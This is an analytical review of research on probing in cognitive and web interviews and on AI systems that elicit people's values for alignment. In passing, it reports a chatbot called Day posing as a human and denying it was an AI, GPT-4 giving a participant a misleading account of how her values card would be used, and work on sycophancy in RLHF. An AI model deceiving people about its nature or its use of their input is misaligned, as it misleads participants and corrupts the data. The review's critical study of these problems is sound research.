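What people say when thinking aloud is often too fragmentary to interpret, so interviewers rarely rely on it alone and also ask probing questions. Probing can produce false alarms, in which the interviewer concludes that a respondent had a problem with a question when the respondent did not.

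*Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (Blair and Conrad, 2009) compared two instructions for probing. One group of interviewers could probe only about something the respondent had said or done. The other could probe whenever they thought it was appropriate. Independent judges then listened to all the interviews and decided where respondents had had problems.

The judges agreed surprisingly little, though they agreed more about the restricted interviews, which turned up fewer possible problems. When interviewers in either group probed beyond what the respondent had reported, they tended to see problems that most judges did not. Even so, the judges reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair.

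This suggests that researchers can learn something from a set of interviews even if they can't trust their reading of any single exchange. The same might be true of why-chains, but only if the errors differ between interviews. If every interviewer keeps asking until the respondent names a value, the errors all go in the same direction, and more interviews won't cancel them out.

In the 2025 study, Conrad and colleagues tested whether the wording of a probe could create a false alarm. They used 45 draft questions for a survey of Latino health, covering subjects such as family, gender roles and cultural values. For each question they invented an interpretation they thought few people would have, such as that the people doing the judging were strangers. In 41 of the 67 interviews they analysed, the interviewer asked whether the respondent had understood the question in this unlikely way. In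 the other 26, the interviewer asked openly how the respondent had understood it. The table shows the average share of probes that got each response.

| Response | Yes-or-no probe | Open probe |
|---|---|---|
| only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| the unlikely interpretation and another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| "no", without an alternative | 41.6% | – |

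The paper concludes that people confirmed the unlikely interpretation more than four times as often as others volunteered it, but this comparison counts partial agreement in the yes-or-no group (45.2% in total) and not in the open group (9.6%). With partial agreement included in both groups, the figures are 45.2% and 22.8%, so people gave the unlikely interpretation about twice as often when the interviewer suggested it, which is still a large effect. If the open probes show how people really understood the questions, about half of the confirmations were false.

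Open probes may miss some interpretations, however. Conrad and colleagues reasonably argue that people had no time to forget their thoughts, but someone who pictured both neighbours and strangers may mention only the neighbours. The results for education make it harder to explain the difference between the two kinds of probe by such omissions. With yes-or-no probes, people without a bachelor's degree gave the unlikely interpretation 53% of the time and graduates 31%. With open probes, the figures were 21% and 26%. Conrad and colleagues suggest that people agreed to save effort. They found no sign that people agreed out of politeness, since none of the Latino groups agreed more often than the non-Latino white respondents, although there were only ten non-Latino white respondents.

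They advise interviewers to use yes-or-no probes only to check something the respondent has already said or implied. In laddering, "So it's about freedom?" would be a poor probe if Ruth had talked only about her shopping records, but more defensible if she had just said she felt trapped.

Interviewers who avoid suggestions may still miss problems if they talk to too few people. *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (Blair and Conrad, 2011) models how the chance of finding a problem depends on how common it is and how well the interview detects it. Suppose a problem affects 10% of people and an interview reveals it half the time in those it affects. Each interview then has a 5% chance of revealing it. Five interviews have about a 23% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵), and it takes 45 to reach 90%. When Blair and Conrad simulated different sample sizes with real interviews,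 larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones had missed.

### Probing on a screen

Researchers can now collect far more answers by putting probes in online surveys, a method called web probing. People answer a survey question and then usually type their reply to the probe on the next page. According to Behr and Neuert (2023), web probing finds very similar problems to face-to-face interviews and leads to the same suggestions for rewording. But people write shorter answers and skip more probes, and no interviewer is there to follow up when an answer is incomplete. Chatbots could follow up instead, and *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes an experiment that varied how they probe.

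Web surveys also make it easy to test when to ask a probe. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, had 2,184 people in Germany rate their satisfaction with their life, then their relationship, then their health. She also asked which aspects of their life they had considered when they gave the first rating. Some people saw this probe straight after that rating, and others after all three ratings and ten unrelated questions. Half of each group typed their answers, and the other half ticked items on a list. The table shows how many of those who gave a usable answer said they had considered their relationship or their health.

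| | Relationship | Health |
|---|---|---|
| typed, straight away | 16% | 41% |
| typed, later | 26% | 38% |
| ticked, straight away | 49% | 64% |
| ticked, later | 48% | 58% |

Everyone rated their satisfaction with life before they saw the question about relationships, so that question can't have affected what they considered when rating. Yet relationships came up more often in the answers that people typed later. Hadler attributes this to people forgetting some of their thoughts and filling the gap with a subject the survey had just raised. The question may also have reminded some of them of something they really had considered. People who answered later didn't mention health more often, perhaps because so many people mentioned it anyway.

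People were also more likely to leave the typed probe about life satisfaction blank or give an unusable answer when the probe came later (25% against 20%). In a laddering interview, each "why?" asks about the original choice after a longer delay, and each answer can add subjects that the person may borrow in later answers. By the fourth "why?", Ruth has mentioned privacy and control, and either could become part of how she remembers the sign-up page.

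The lists had a larger effect than the delay. Three times as many people ticked "relationship" straight away as typed it. Paul Scanlon, a survey researcher, has promoted probes with ready-made answers, partly because they let researchers measure how common an interpretation is in a large sample. They also produce far fewer unusable answers, 2% to 4% in Hadler's experiment against 20% to 35% for typed ones. But a tick is ambiguous in the same way as a "yes" to a leading probe, because the list may have reminded people of something they had considered or suggested something they felt they should have considered.

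### Whether probes change the other answers

In a randomised experiment reported in *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys* (2025), Hadler had people answer identical questions with or without open probes. In most cases, the probes had no effect on how people answered. However, people who received probes were more likely to abandon the survey, and they more often went back and changed earlier answers.

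Probing had no effect on most answers, which is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants to ask people about their reasons. The changed answers are harder to interpret. Someone who has to explain a rating may notice that she misread the scale and correct her rating, which improves the data. But she may instead adjust the rating to match the explanation she has just typed, which only makes the data look more consistent.

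Answers may also get worse as probes accumulate. Behr et al. (2012) found that people became less likely to answer a probe the more probes they had already seen. Those who did answer wrote slightly more as they went on. This could mean that they were warming up, or that the people with least to say had stopped answering. Either way, average answer length was a poor guide to whether people were tiring. Nobody in that study received more than six probes.

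In *Effects of the Number of Open-Ended Probing Questions on Response Quality*, Neuert and Lenzner (2021) gave 240 people in Germany the same 26 survey questions about security in their neighbourhood. One group received 13 probes, and the other received those 13 plus 8 more. They compared the two groups' answers to the 13 shared probes.

| | 13 probes | 21 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Probes not answered | 19.4% | 20.3% |
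| Answers that could not be interpreted | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Average words per probe | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Average time per probe | 37.7 seconds | 42.6 seconds |
| People who abandoned the survey | 13.0% | 18.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two groups raised similar themes. Neuert and Lenzner conclude that people will answer at least 21 probes without a loss of quality. That conclusion is a little strong for a study of this size. In both versions, people skipped more probes as the survey went on, and in the second half the group with 21 probes skipped almost every shared probe more often than the other group. More people gave up in the longer version, and the comparison of answers leaves them out. The longer version also paid €2.00 instead of €1.50, which may have kept some people going.

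More importantly, the probes were spread over six questions or blocks of questions, whereas a why-chain keeps asking about the same thing. Someone who has explained how safe she feels at night can start afresh when the next probe asks which parks she had in mind. *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing on Responses* is a closer comparison because its follow-up responded to the person's own typed answer. Many people skipped the initial question and even more skipped the follow-up, especially if the subject didn't interest them. The follow-up improved some people's answers, particularly among those who were very interested. So a second question about the same answer may have drawbacks that 21 separate probes do not, but people who care about the subject may have more to say.

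### "What came to mind?" and "Why is that important?"

There is good reason to expect fewer invented answers to "What came to mind?" than to "Why is that important?", although both questions are open and neither suggests a particular answer. The first asks for a memory that may be only seconds old, and "nothing much" is an acceptable reply. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they have been paying attention to, and Ericsson and Simon's theory covers reports of this kind. The second question asks for a justification, which people can usually provide whether or not they had one before.

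Economists who study beliefs and choices have come to value open questions for a similar reason. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Survey Data* that such questions don't prime people with any particular answer, and they called an earlier version of their review "Measuring What Is Top of Mind". But an open question can still ask for a justification, so open wording alone doesn't determine whether a probe disturbs the answer.

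The thoughts that came to mind during a decision may also be a poor guide to what a person values. Suppose a nurse turns down a job in another city after thinking about rent and train fares. She never thought about her elderly mother, because she had long since ruled out living far from her. If an interviewer asks what came to mind, she will truthfully say "the rent". If the interviewer asks why staying matters to her, she may mention her mother, and this may be the better explanation. Asking only about thoughts reduces the risk of invented reasons but makes it easier to miss values that people take for granted. Also, a thought that did come to mind may not have affected the choice.

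Researchers have tested parts of this distinction on values, but these experiments don't compare the two questions directly. The questions in Conrad and colleagues' study were often about values, but neither of their probes asked why. Maio and Olson showed that analysing reasons can change how people rate their values, but they didn't compare this with having people report their thoughts. Fox, Ericsson and Best compared reporting thoughts with explaining them, but they looked at the effect on task performance.

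The closest experiment is by Meitinger, Braun and Behr (2018), in *Sequence matters in web probing*. They asked 1,354 people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Spain and Mexico how important it is that people convicted of serious crimes lose their citizen rights. They then asked everyone why they had chosen their rating, which rights they had in mind, and what they considered a serious crime. Half received these probes in that order and half in reverse.

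The order of the probes affected people's motivation and the quality and content of their answers, but the effects differed by country. Because everyone received all three probes, the experiment shows that the probes can interfere with each other, but not which one gives the most accurate answer. Meitinger and colleagues also expected some people to justify their opinion even when asked only for a definition, as earlier studies had found. Those people might then see no point in the later question about their reasons. One British respondent wrote, "I HAVE ALREADY ANSWERED THIS!!!!"

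Interviewers who ask about thoughts to avoid justifications may get justifications anyway. Someone who has just said that a value is extremely important may hear any follow-up as a request to defend it, and may answer "What came to mind?" the same way as "Why?" unless the interviewer makes clear that a stray or trivial thought is welcome.

None of these studies used a why-chain, in which each question is about the previous answer. The longest, Neuert and Lenzner's (2023) *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing*, studied several open probes about the same survey question. The claim that "what came to mind?" disturbs people's values less than a series of whys is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. An interviewer who wants both kinds of answer could ask for the rating first, then for the thoughts behind it, and then for reasons. If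 Hadler is right that people fill gaps in their memory with whatever has come up since, asking for reasons before thoughts would give them more to fill those gaps with.

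## AI systems that collect people's reasons

Laddering and cognitive interviews need trained interviewers, which keeps most studies small. Language models can now ask the questions instead, and in several recent systems they also write the final version of the person's reason. A model can therefore change a person's answer twice, first by how it asks the question and again when it rewords the answer.

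### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed a method called moral graph elicitation. They wanted to replace vague words such as "freedom" with something precise enough to guide a chatbot. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

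The chatbot therefore mostly asks what people pay attention to when they choose, which is closer to "What came to mind?" than to "Why is that important?" The study recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a son who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply and then followed up. The paper leaves the prompts to an online repository, but it describes four kinds of follow-up:

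- what the person pays attention to in similar choices
- what good thing a rule is there to protect, if the person has answered with a rule or slogan
- a story about a time when the person lived by the value
- what someone they admire for having the value would pay attention to

Asking for a story has the same advantage as the better laddering probes, because the answer is about a specific event. The question about an admired person is more like the third-person probe, and the answer may describe only that person.

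GPT-4 then drafts a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a card, but this doesn't show that nearly all of them held such a value before the interview. GPT-4 is instructed to keep asking until it can confidently write a card, so the interview isn't designed to record "I have no further reason" as a result.

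The paper includes one complete conversation, which shows how much the model can contribute to a participant's answers. The participant says that the girl should do what Jesus would want, because life is sacred, the baby feels pain and abortion is murder. GPT-4 then asks six rounds of follow-up questions. When it asks about a difficult decision that her faith guided, she describes a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She says she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself, but her faith has since matured and she has changed her mind. In the sixth round, GPT-4 asks whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agrees in almost the same words.

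GPT-4 then drafts a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she never brought up, and leaves out the sacredness of life, which was among her first reasons. She approves it "as long as the person is a Christian", because she thinks it would be wrong to encourage anyone in another religion. GPT-4 asks whether she is satisfied with the card as it is, and she says no. It tells her that the card is about how ChatGPT should treat her specifically, and asks again. She replies, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanks her for submitting her value but doesn't show her a revised card.

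This explanation was misleading because the project combines people's cards into a single guide for a model that many people would use. The card is also a poor account of her operative reasons, since her faith had not guided the one decision she described in any detail. It may still be close to a reason she endorses now, if ChatGPT applies it only to Christians.

Most participants were happy with the process, and 89.1% felt well represented by it. Approving a card shows that someone endorses the text after reading it, but not that the value guided their choices before the conversation, or that they would have rejected a different card. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, many people didn't notice that their answers about their own moral views had been reversed, so people might also accept a fluent card that is slightly wrong.

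Some participants judged a card that GPT-4 had written for someone else. Before showing a new card, the system looked for an existing one that seemed to express the same value, and showed that one instead if it found a match. Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants about this, and 95% said that the merged card represented them well. The matching may have been accurate, or the cards may have been general enough to suit many people.

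Another result gives some support to the second explanation. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own scenario. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But a card about abortion that seems just as wise for a boy's homework may not offer much guidance on either. The system had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which would make the two rates more alike.

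To rank the cards, GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline comes to think that curiosity is a better route to achievement. If most participants say the person became wiser, the second value ranks above the first in that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 of these rankings. The model supplies the arguments for the ranking as well as the wording of the values, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants also reported leaving with a better idea of what mattered to them, although the conversation may have changed what mattered to them.

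### Grounded Constitutional AI

Some developers train models to follow a constitution, a written list of principles such as "do not use offensive language". *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for building a constitution from reasons that people have already written down, without asking them follow-up questions.

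An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model guess the principles from preference labels alone. Bell and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a real example. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says that it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, says that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and offers to help if the user can explain. Annotators preferred the longer response. From the label alone, a model might conclude that people want more detail, but the annotators wrote that the first response was "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive.

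This is a good argument for collecting reasons, because a label can fit many different principles. The paper also treats the written explanation as the annotators' actual reason. But the annotators may have slightly preferred the longer answer without noticing, as shoppers did the stockings on the right, and then found a sensible objection to the shorter one. The written reason shows what they were willing to defend, which is useful for a constitution even if it isn't the whole cause of their choice.

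The method uses two sources. HelpSteer2 is a dataset in which annotators compared AI responses and justified their preferences. PRISM includes a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general, before they talked to any of the models in the study. Language models and other software then process the text in four steps:

1. A model rewrites each justification as a general principle, or as several if it makes several points. It also splits each PRISM statement into separate principles.
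2. A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. A model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The system scores the summaries and keeps the five best from each source.

The scoring differs between the sources. For a principle from justifications, a model looks at each pair of responses and picks the one that fits the principle better, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The score is the number of times the model's choice matches the annotators' preference, divided by the number of relevant pairs plus 9. A principle that is relevant to 100 pairs and matches the annotators on 70 of them scores 70/109, or 64%. One that is relevant to only 10 pairs and matches on 9 scores 9/19, or 47%, so the formula penalises principles that rarely apply. PRISM statements have no preferences to predict, so the system instead favours groups whose members are close in meaning.

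A principle can predict choices without being the reason for them. If polite responses also tend to be longer, "give detailed answers" will predict the choices of annotators who cared only about politeness. The scoring therefore brings back some of the ambiguity that the written reasons were meant to remove. The rewriting also discards detail, because the prompt tells the model not to mention specifics. One of the final ten principles is "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner". It covers the complaint about the dismissive reply, but a reader couldn't tell from it what the complaint was. The annotators never see these principles. Bell and colleagues say the principles are only candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

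In a test of the method, 51 people compared its constitution with one that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from the HelpSteer2 labels. The table shows how many favoured each.

| | Reasons and value statements | Labels alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would prefer it personally | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Would prefer it for governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
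| More acceptable to a diverse society | 25 | 10 | 16 |

These results don't show that people's reasons improved the constitution, because only one of the two constitutions also drew on PRISM. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that valued safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution that included PRISM. Those themes are much more common in PRISM than in the HelpSteer2 justifications. Fairness, for example, appears in 11.5% of PRISM statements and 0.7% of justifications. PRISM could therefore account for most of that constitution's advantage. A better test would compare principles from labels with principles from justifications and leave PRISM out of both.

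The advantage also disappeared when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time. The two sets scored about the same on most measures, and the principles from labels alone scored slightly higher for fairness (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, which seems right. A list of ten principles about clear and detailed answers may contain nothing objectionable but not mention harm. Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each constitution and tested the models with 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of answers from the other. PRISM could also explain this difference.

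### Interviews conducted by AI

Other systems conduct whole interviews and leave the analysis to researchers. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that divides an interviewer's work among several language models. Researchers write the main questions, which the platform can ask word for word. One model writes follow-ups, and another assesses after each one whether there have been enough. If the platform detects a refusal to answer, it moves on. Laddering manuals, by contrast, teach interviewers techniques for getting answers from reluctant respondents.

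In a pilot, 40 university students answered questions by text chat about how they seek academic help. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a trained human interviewer or to the AI, and told them which one they had. Students wrote 38% more per answer for the human interviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI asked more questions because it needed less time to compose them, so it collected more text overall. The researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.9 in both groups, and specificity averaged 3.8 with humans and 3.5 with the AI.

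Forty people are too few to show that the two kinds of interviewer are equally good, and the pilot used a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. The ratings also can't separate real reasons from invented ones, because invented reasons can be relevant and specific too.

*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes an interviewer that plans ahead. The paper scores an interview with the formula U = αC − βL + γE, where C measures how well the interview covers the subtopics that researchers planned, L is a penalty for length, and E measures how well it covers relevant subtopics that come up unplanned. The tests used 48 planned subtopics and weights of α = 1/48, β = 1/72 and γ = 1/24, with no penalty for the first ten questions. An interview that fully covered the plan and two unplanned subtopics in 46 questions would score 1 − 36/72 + 2/24, or about 0.58.

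The credit for one unplanned subtopic offsets the penalty for three questions, so further probing is justified by this measure whenever three more questions are likely to turn one up. The score does not depend on whether the answer is true. A theme that a respondent thinks of only because of the question earns as much credit as one they have had in mind for years.

SparkMe uses a version of the same formula to choose its questions. Every two turns, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue, with a language model playing the respondent, and favours the most promising direction. In one test, the respondent being interviewed was also a model, playing a lawyer. SparkMe suggested that AI was a kind of "stress test" for the lawyer's reasoning, and asked how the lawyer intentionally designed prompts to produce such insights. The simulated lawyer replied that it treated AI as "a deliberate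 stress test". Real people may be less likely to adopt an interviewer's suggestion, but the yes-or-no probes that Conrad and colleagues tested had a similar effect on them.

In one study, 70 workers from seven professions talked about AI in their jobs, half with SparkMe and half with MimiTalk, another AI interviewer. Participants rated SparkMe higher for depth (4.06 against 3.09 out of 5) and for adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research then rated 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them.

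| Expert rating, 1 to 5 | SparkMe | MimiTalk | Agreement between experts (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for useful detail | 3.85 | 2.70 | 0.15 |
| Building on what people said | 4.00 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Leaving people to frame their own account | 3.75 | 4.20 | 0.48 |

Agreement is 1 when experts give identical ratings and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The experts barely agreed about how good the probing was in individual transcripts, but four of the five rated SparkMe's probing higher than MimiTalk's on average. So SparkMe probably probes better, but how much better is uncertain.

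The third row matters more for anyone collecting reasons. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but some experts also said that SparkMe's questions were sometimes long, had several parts or were so heavily framed that they might restrict what people said. Anugraha and colleagues had another AI model check the questions for leading wording, and it put only two of SparkMe's and three of MimiTalk's in the worst category. But a question that isn't obviously leading can still suggest what a thoughtful answer would look like. The study included no human interviewers, so it can't show whether they would do better.

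Some people find AI follow-ups too shallow. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), a customised version of ChatGPT interviewed 66 people in Brazil by voice for 10 to 15 minutes. Half discussed how they restructure code, and half discussed using AI to help manage software projects. The researchers told ChatGPT to ask for concrete examples when an answer was vague. Sixty people rated the experience positively, but 19 complained that the questions were generic, 19 that ChatGPT wasn't sensitive enough to their answers, and 18 that the interview lacked depth. On an ambiguously worded question about AI and human interviewers, 13 leaned towards the AI, 25 leaned towards a human and 28 chose the midpoint.

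ChatGPT also summarised each interview, and participants submitted the summaries themselves. Of the 66 submissions, 61 had the expected format. Two were about a different subject from the one on the participant's questionnaire, and another contained only an offer from ChatGPT to organise some content. One participant reported that ChatGPT had mistaken a cough for an answer. Gheyi and colleagues say they couldn't check whether the summaries were faithful because they didn't systematically collect the conversations. A reader of a summary couldn't tell, for example, whether ChatGPT had turned "I usually do it that way" into a principle about code quality.

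*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI interviews about migration policy with 571 people in Germany. A language model divided people's answers into short units and labelled them by subject and type of argument, and trained researchers checked the units and labels. Humanitarian concerns made up 12% of the units from supporters of the left-wing party Die Linke and 1% of those from supporters of the AfD, which opposes immigration. The AI interviewer had essentially the same instructions for everyone, so general pressure to elaborate can't easily explain this difference.

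The paper also aims to capture how people reason about an issue, but the evidence for this is weaker because the interviews show how people argue when an interviewer asks them to elaborate. Among each party's supporters, about half of the arguments were bare claims and evaluations. These people may hold their views without much supporting reasoning, or they may not have felt like typing it out. Typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, much more so than spoken ones, so a short late answer may reflect fatigue rather than the end of someone's reasons.

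### Values from casual conversation

A model can also infer people's values without asking about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat about their daily lives with a chatbot called Day, typically in about eight sessions over several weeks. A language model then used each person's messages to predict their answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire, and the researchers compared the predictions with the person's own answers.

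The two sets of answers agreed moderately. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued making their own choices and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When people saw charts of their own answers and the model's without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Yet 13 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, including at least eight who had preferred their own chart. Being impressed by a model's account of one's values is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

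This approach has an advantage over why-questions, because people who complain about a boring job aren't trying to justify anything. But Day also suggested explanations to participants. It told one that being everyone's emotional support had probably kept them from learning to celebrate their own successes, and asked whether this was why they feared hearing what their partner saw in them. If the participant took up that idea, the model would later find it in their messages. Day also posed as a person, saying that it lived in the Pacific Northwest and, in at least one conversation, denying that it was an AI. This resembles the invented confessions that Reynolds and Gutman considered very risky in laddering, but Day kept up the pretence for weeks.

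The questionnaire is also a limited standard, because it records the values people endorse. If someone says that tradition matters a great deal but never acts on it, a model that gives tradition a low score may describe that person accurately even though it doesn't match the questionnaire. Yun and colleagues mainly studied how people react to a model's account of their values, and their comparison can't show whether the model or the questionnaire better predicts what people do.

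### The number of follow-ups

The systems differ in how far they question people, who writes the final reason and how anyone checks it.

| Study | Follow-up questions | Who words the final reason | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues | until the model can write a card; six rounds in the printed example | GPT-4 | the participant's approval |
| Bell and colleagues | none | GPT-4.1 models | predicting preferences, or similarity to other statements |
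| Gårdhus and colleagues | until a model judges there are enough | the respondent | researchers rate relevance and specificity |
| Anugraha and colleagues | usually one or two questions per subtopic in simulations | the respondent, then a summary | ratings by participants, their peers and experts |
| Gheyi and colleagues | short ones, when needed | ChatGPT | format and subject of the summary |
| Wuttke and colleagues | the model decides, within a guide | the respondent | trained researchers check the labels |
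| Yun and colleagues | whatever comes up in conversation | a language model | comparison with a questionnaire |

Only Bell and colleagues compare reasons with choices, and they do so across a whole dataset, not for each annotator. The other checks test whether people accept an account, or whether it is relevant, detailed or properly labelled.

In several of these systems, a model determines when the questions stop, so the length of a chain can depend on which model the researchers use. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before Wuttke and colleagues ran their study. When they tried it with the same prompts, it produced off-topic questions and so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. If a newer model elicits deeper reasons than an older one, the cause may be longer questioning rather than more reflective respondents.

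None of these seven studies randomly varied the number of follow-ups. The AInterviewer pilot randomly assigned people to a human or AI interviewer, but the AI also asked more questions, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the interviewer from that of the extra questions. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice, text or a choice between them. Researchers could use the AInterviewer platform, which can already randomly assign people to interviews of different lengths, to test whether the answer to a fifth "why?" adds information.

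## What distorted reasons would do to an AI trained on them

People can invent a reason, change their view while explaining it, or say what they think the questioner wants to hear. A developer who trains a model on their answers may pass these errors on to the model. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. Developers treat the reasons people give as evidence of what they value.
2. Repeated questions push those reasons in a common direction, for example towards freedom.
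3. Averaging over many people removes random errors but not an error that everyone shares.
4. A model trained on the reasons therefore learns the shared error as if it were a human value.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument at once, but there is some evidence on each step.

### How developers read a written reason

Some developers treat a written reason as a record of what moved the person. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to critique two responses before it picks the better one, and they give it extra reward when its critique resembles a human one. Their appendix assumes that every comparison has an ideal set of qualities, such as accuracy or politeness, each with a weight, and that a critique can identify them. They call this "causal alignment", which amounts to reading the human critique as a statement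 of the annotator's actual reasons.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a model "deceptively aligned" if it picks the right response for the wrong reasons, and they take the human's reasons as the standard. In their example, a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the same set of adverts. The expert noticed that the other set left out the product's name and broke a 100-character limit, while o3-mini praised the preferred set's emojis and labels. The example is persuasive because anyone can count the characters. In less clear cases, a model might cite a real merit that the annotator didn't mention, and the annotator's stated reason might not be why they chose as they did.

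Both papers use reasons from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Wang and colleagues report that these reasons average only 215 characters, which is too short for a chain of answers to repeated why-questions. The worry about repeated questioning therefore applies more to methods like moral graph elicitation than to these reward models.

### Whether questions push people the same way

The best evidence of a common shift comes from conversations with AI, not from why-chains. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people on three real dilemmas and complete a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed text of considerations drawn from the same three models. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's thinking without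 recommending anything or promoting any value.

Compared with the readers, people who talked to a chatbot moved towards "personal focus", giving more weight to their own interests relative to other people and the social order. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the shift had almost disappeared.

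A temporary shift can still get into training data, because a dataset records what people say when they are asked. Rahman and colleagues also found that people's values moved in the same direction, with no sign that they had become more alike, so a developer who looked only at how much annotators disagreed would not notice the shift. But the chatbots chose which considerations to raise, while someone who only asks "why?" raises none, so the effect of that question might be weaker or go in another direction.

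An AI interviewer that offers arguments could have more influence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. People saw each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. For example, one argument against a bedroom being a plausible place to listen to the radio in private was that many people share a home. The table shows how average ratings differed from those of people who saw no argument.

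| | Right answers, social questions | Right answers, general questions | Wrong answers, social questions | Wrong answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Argument against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Grice's maxim of quantity: when someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, people may conclude that it is only plausible. Showing arguments on both sides did not return right answers to the ratings they had without arguments. Those earlier ratings came from a different study, so some of the differences may reflect different raters. But arguments for and against wrong answers had opposite effects, which a difference in raters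 can't easily explain.

If people can be talked into doubting that a bedroom is private, their views on why freedom matters may be at least as easy to influence, since many of them have never considered the question.

### Why more people would not help

Suppose people would rate the importance of freedom at 5 out of 10 on average if nobody questioned them, and a series of whys raises everyone's rating by 1. Individual ratings also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 2. The average of n ratings then has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 people and 0.02 for 10,000. As the sample grows, the average gets closer to 6 instead of 5, so more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong number.

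Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about annotators working under stress. If stress consistently made annotators favour, say, comforting responses, collecting more labels would not remove the preference. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on whether it happens.

Some shared shifts would not affect a reward model, because it learns from the difference between two responses. If questioning makes people rate both responses higher by the same amount, the difference stays the same. But a change in how much weight people give to one value can change the difference. Suppose response A scores 0.8 for respecting the user's freedom and 0.3 for safety, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on each value, A totals 1.1 and B totals 1.3, and the usual formula predicts that people will choose A 45% of the time.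 If questioning doubles the weight on freedom, A totals 1.9 and B totals 1.7, and the prediction rises to 55%, so training with the reward model would now favor A instead of B.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia argue on theoretical grounds that training would pick up one such bias, annotators' tendency to prefer responses that endorse the user's stance. In their idealised model, whether training makes the AI more inclined to agree with users depends on whether annotators have this tendency on average.

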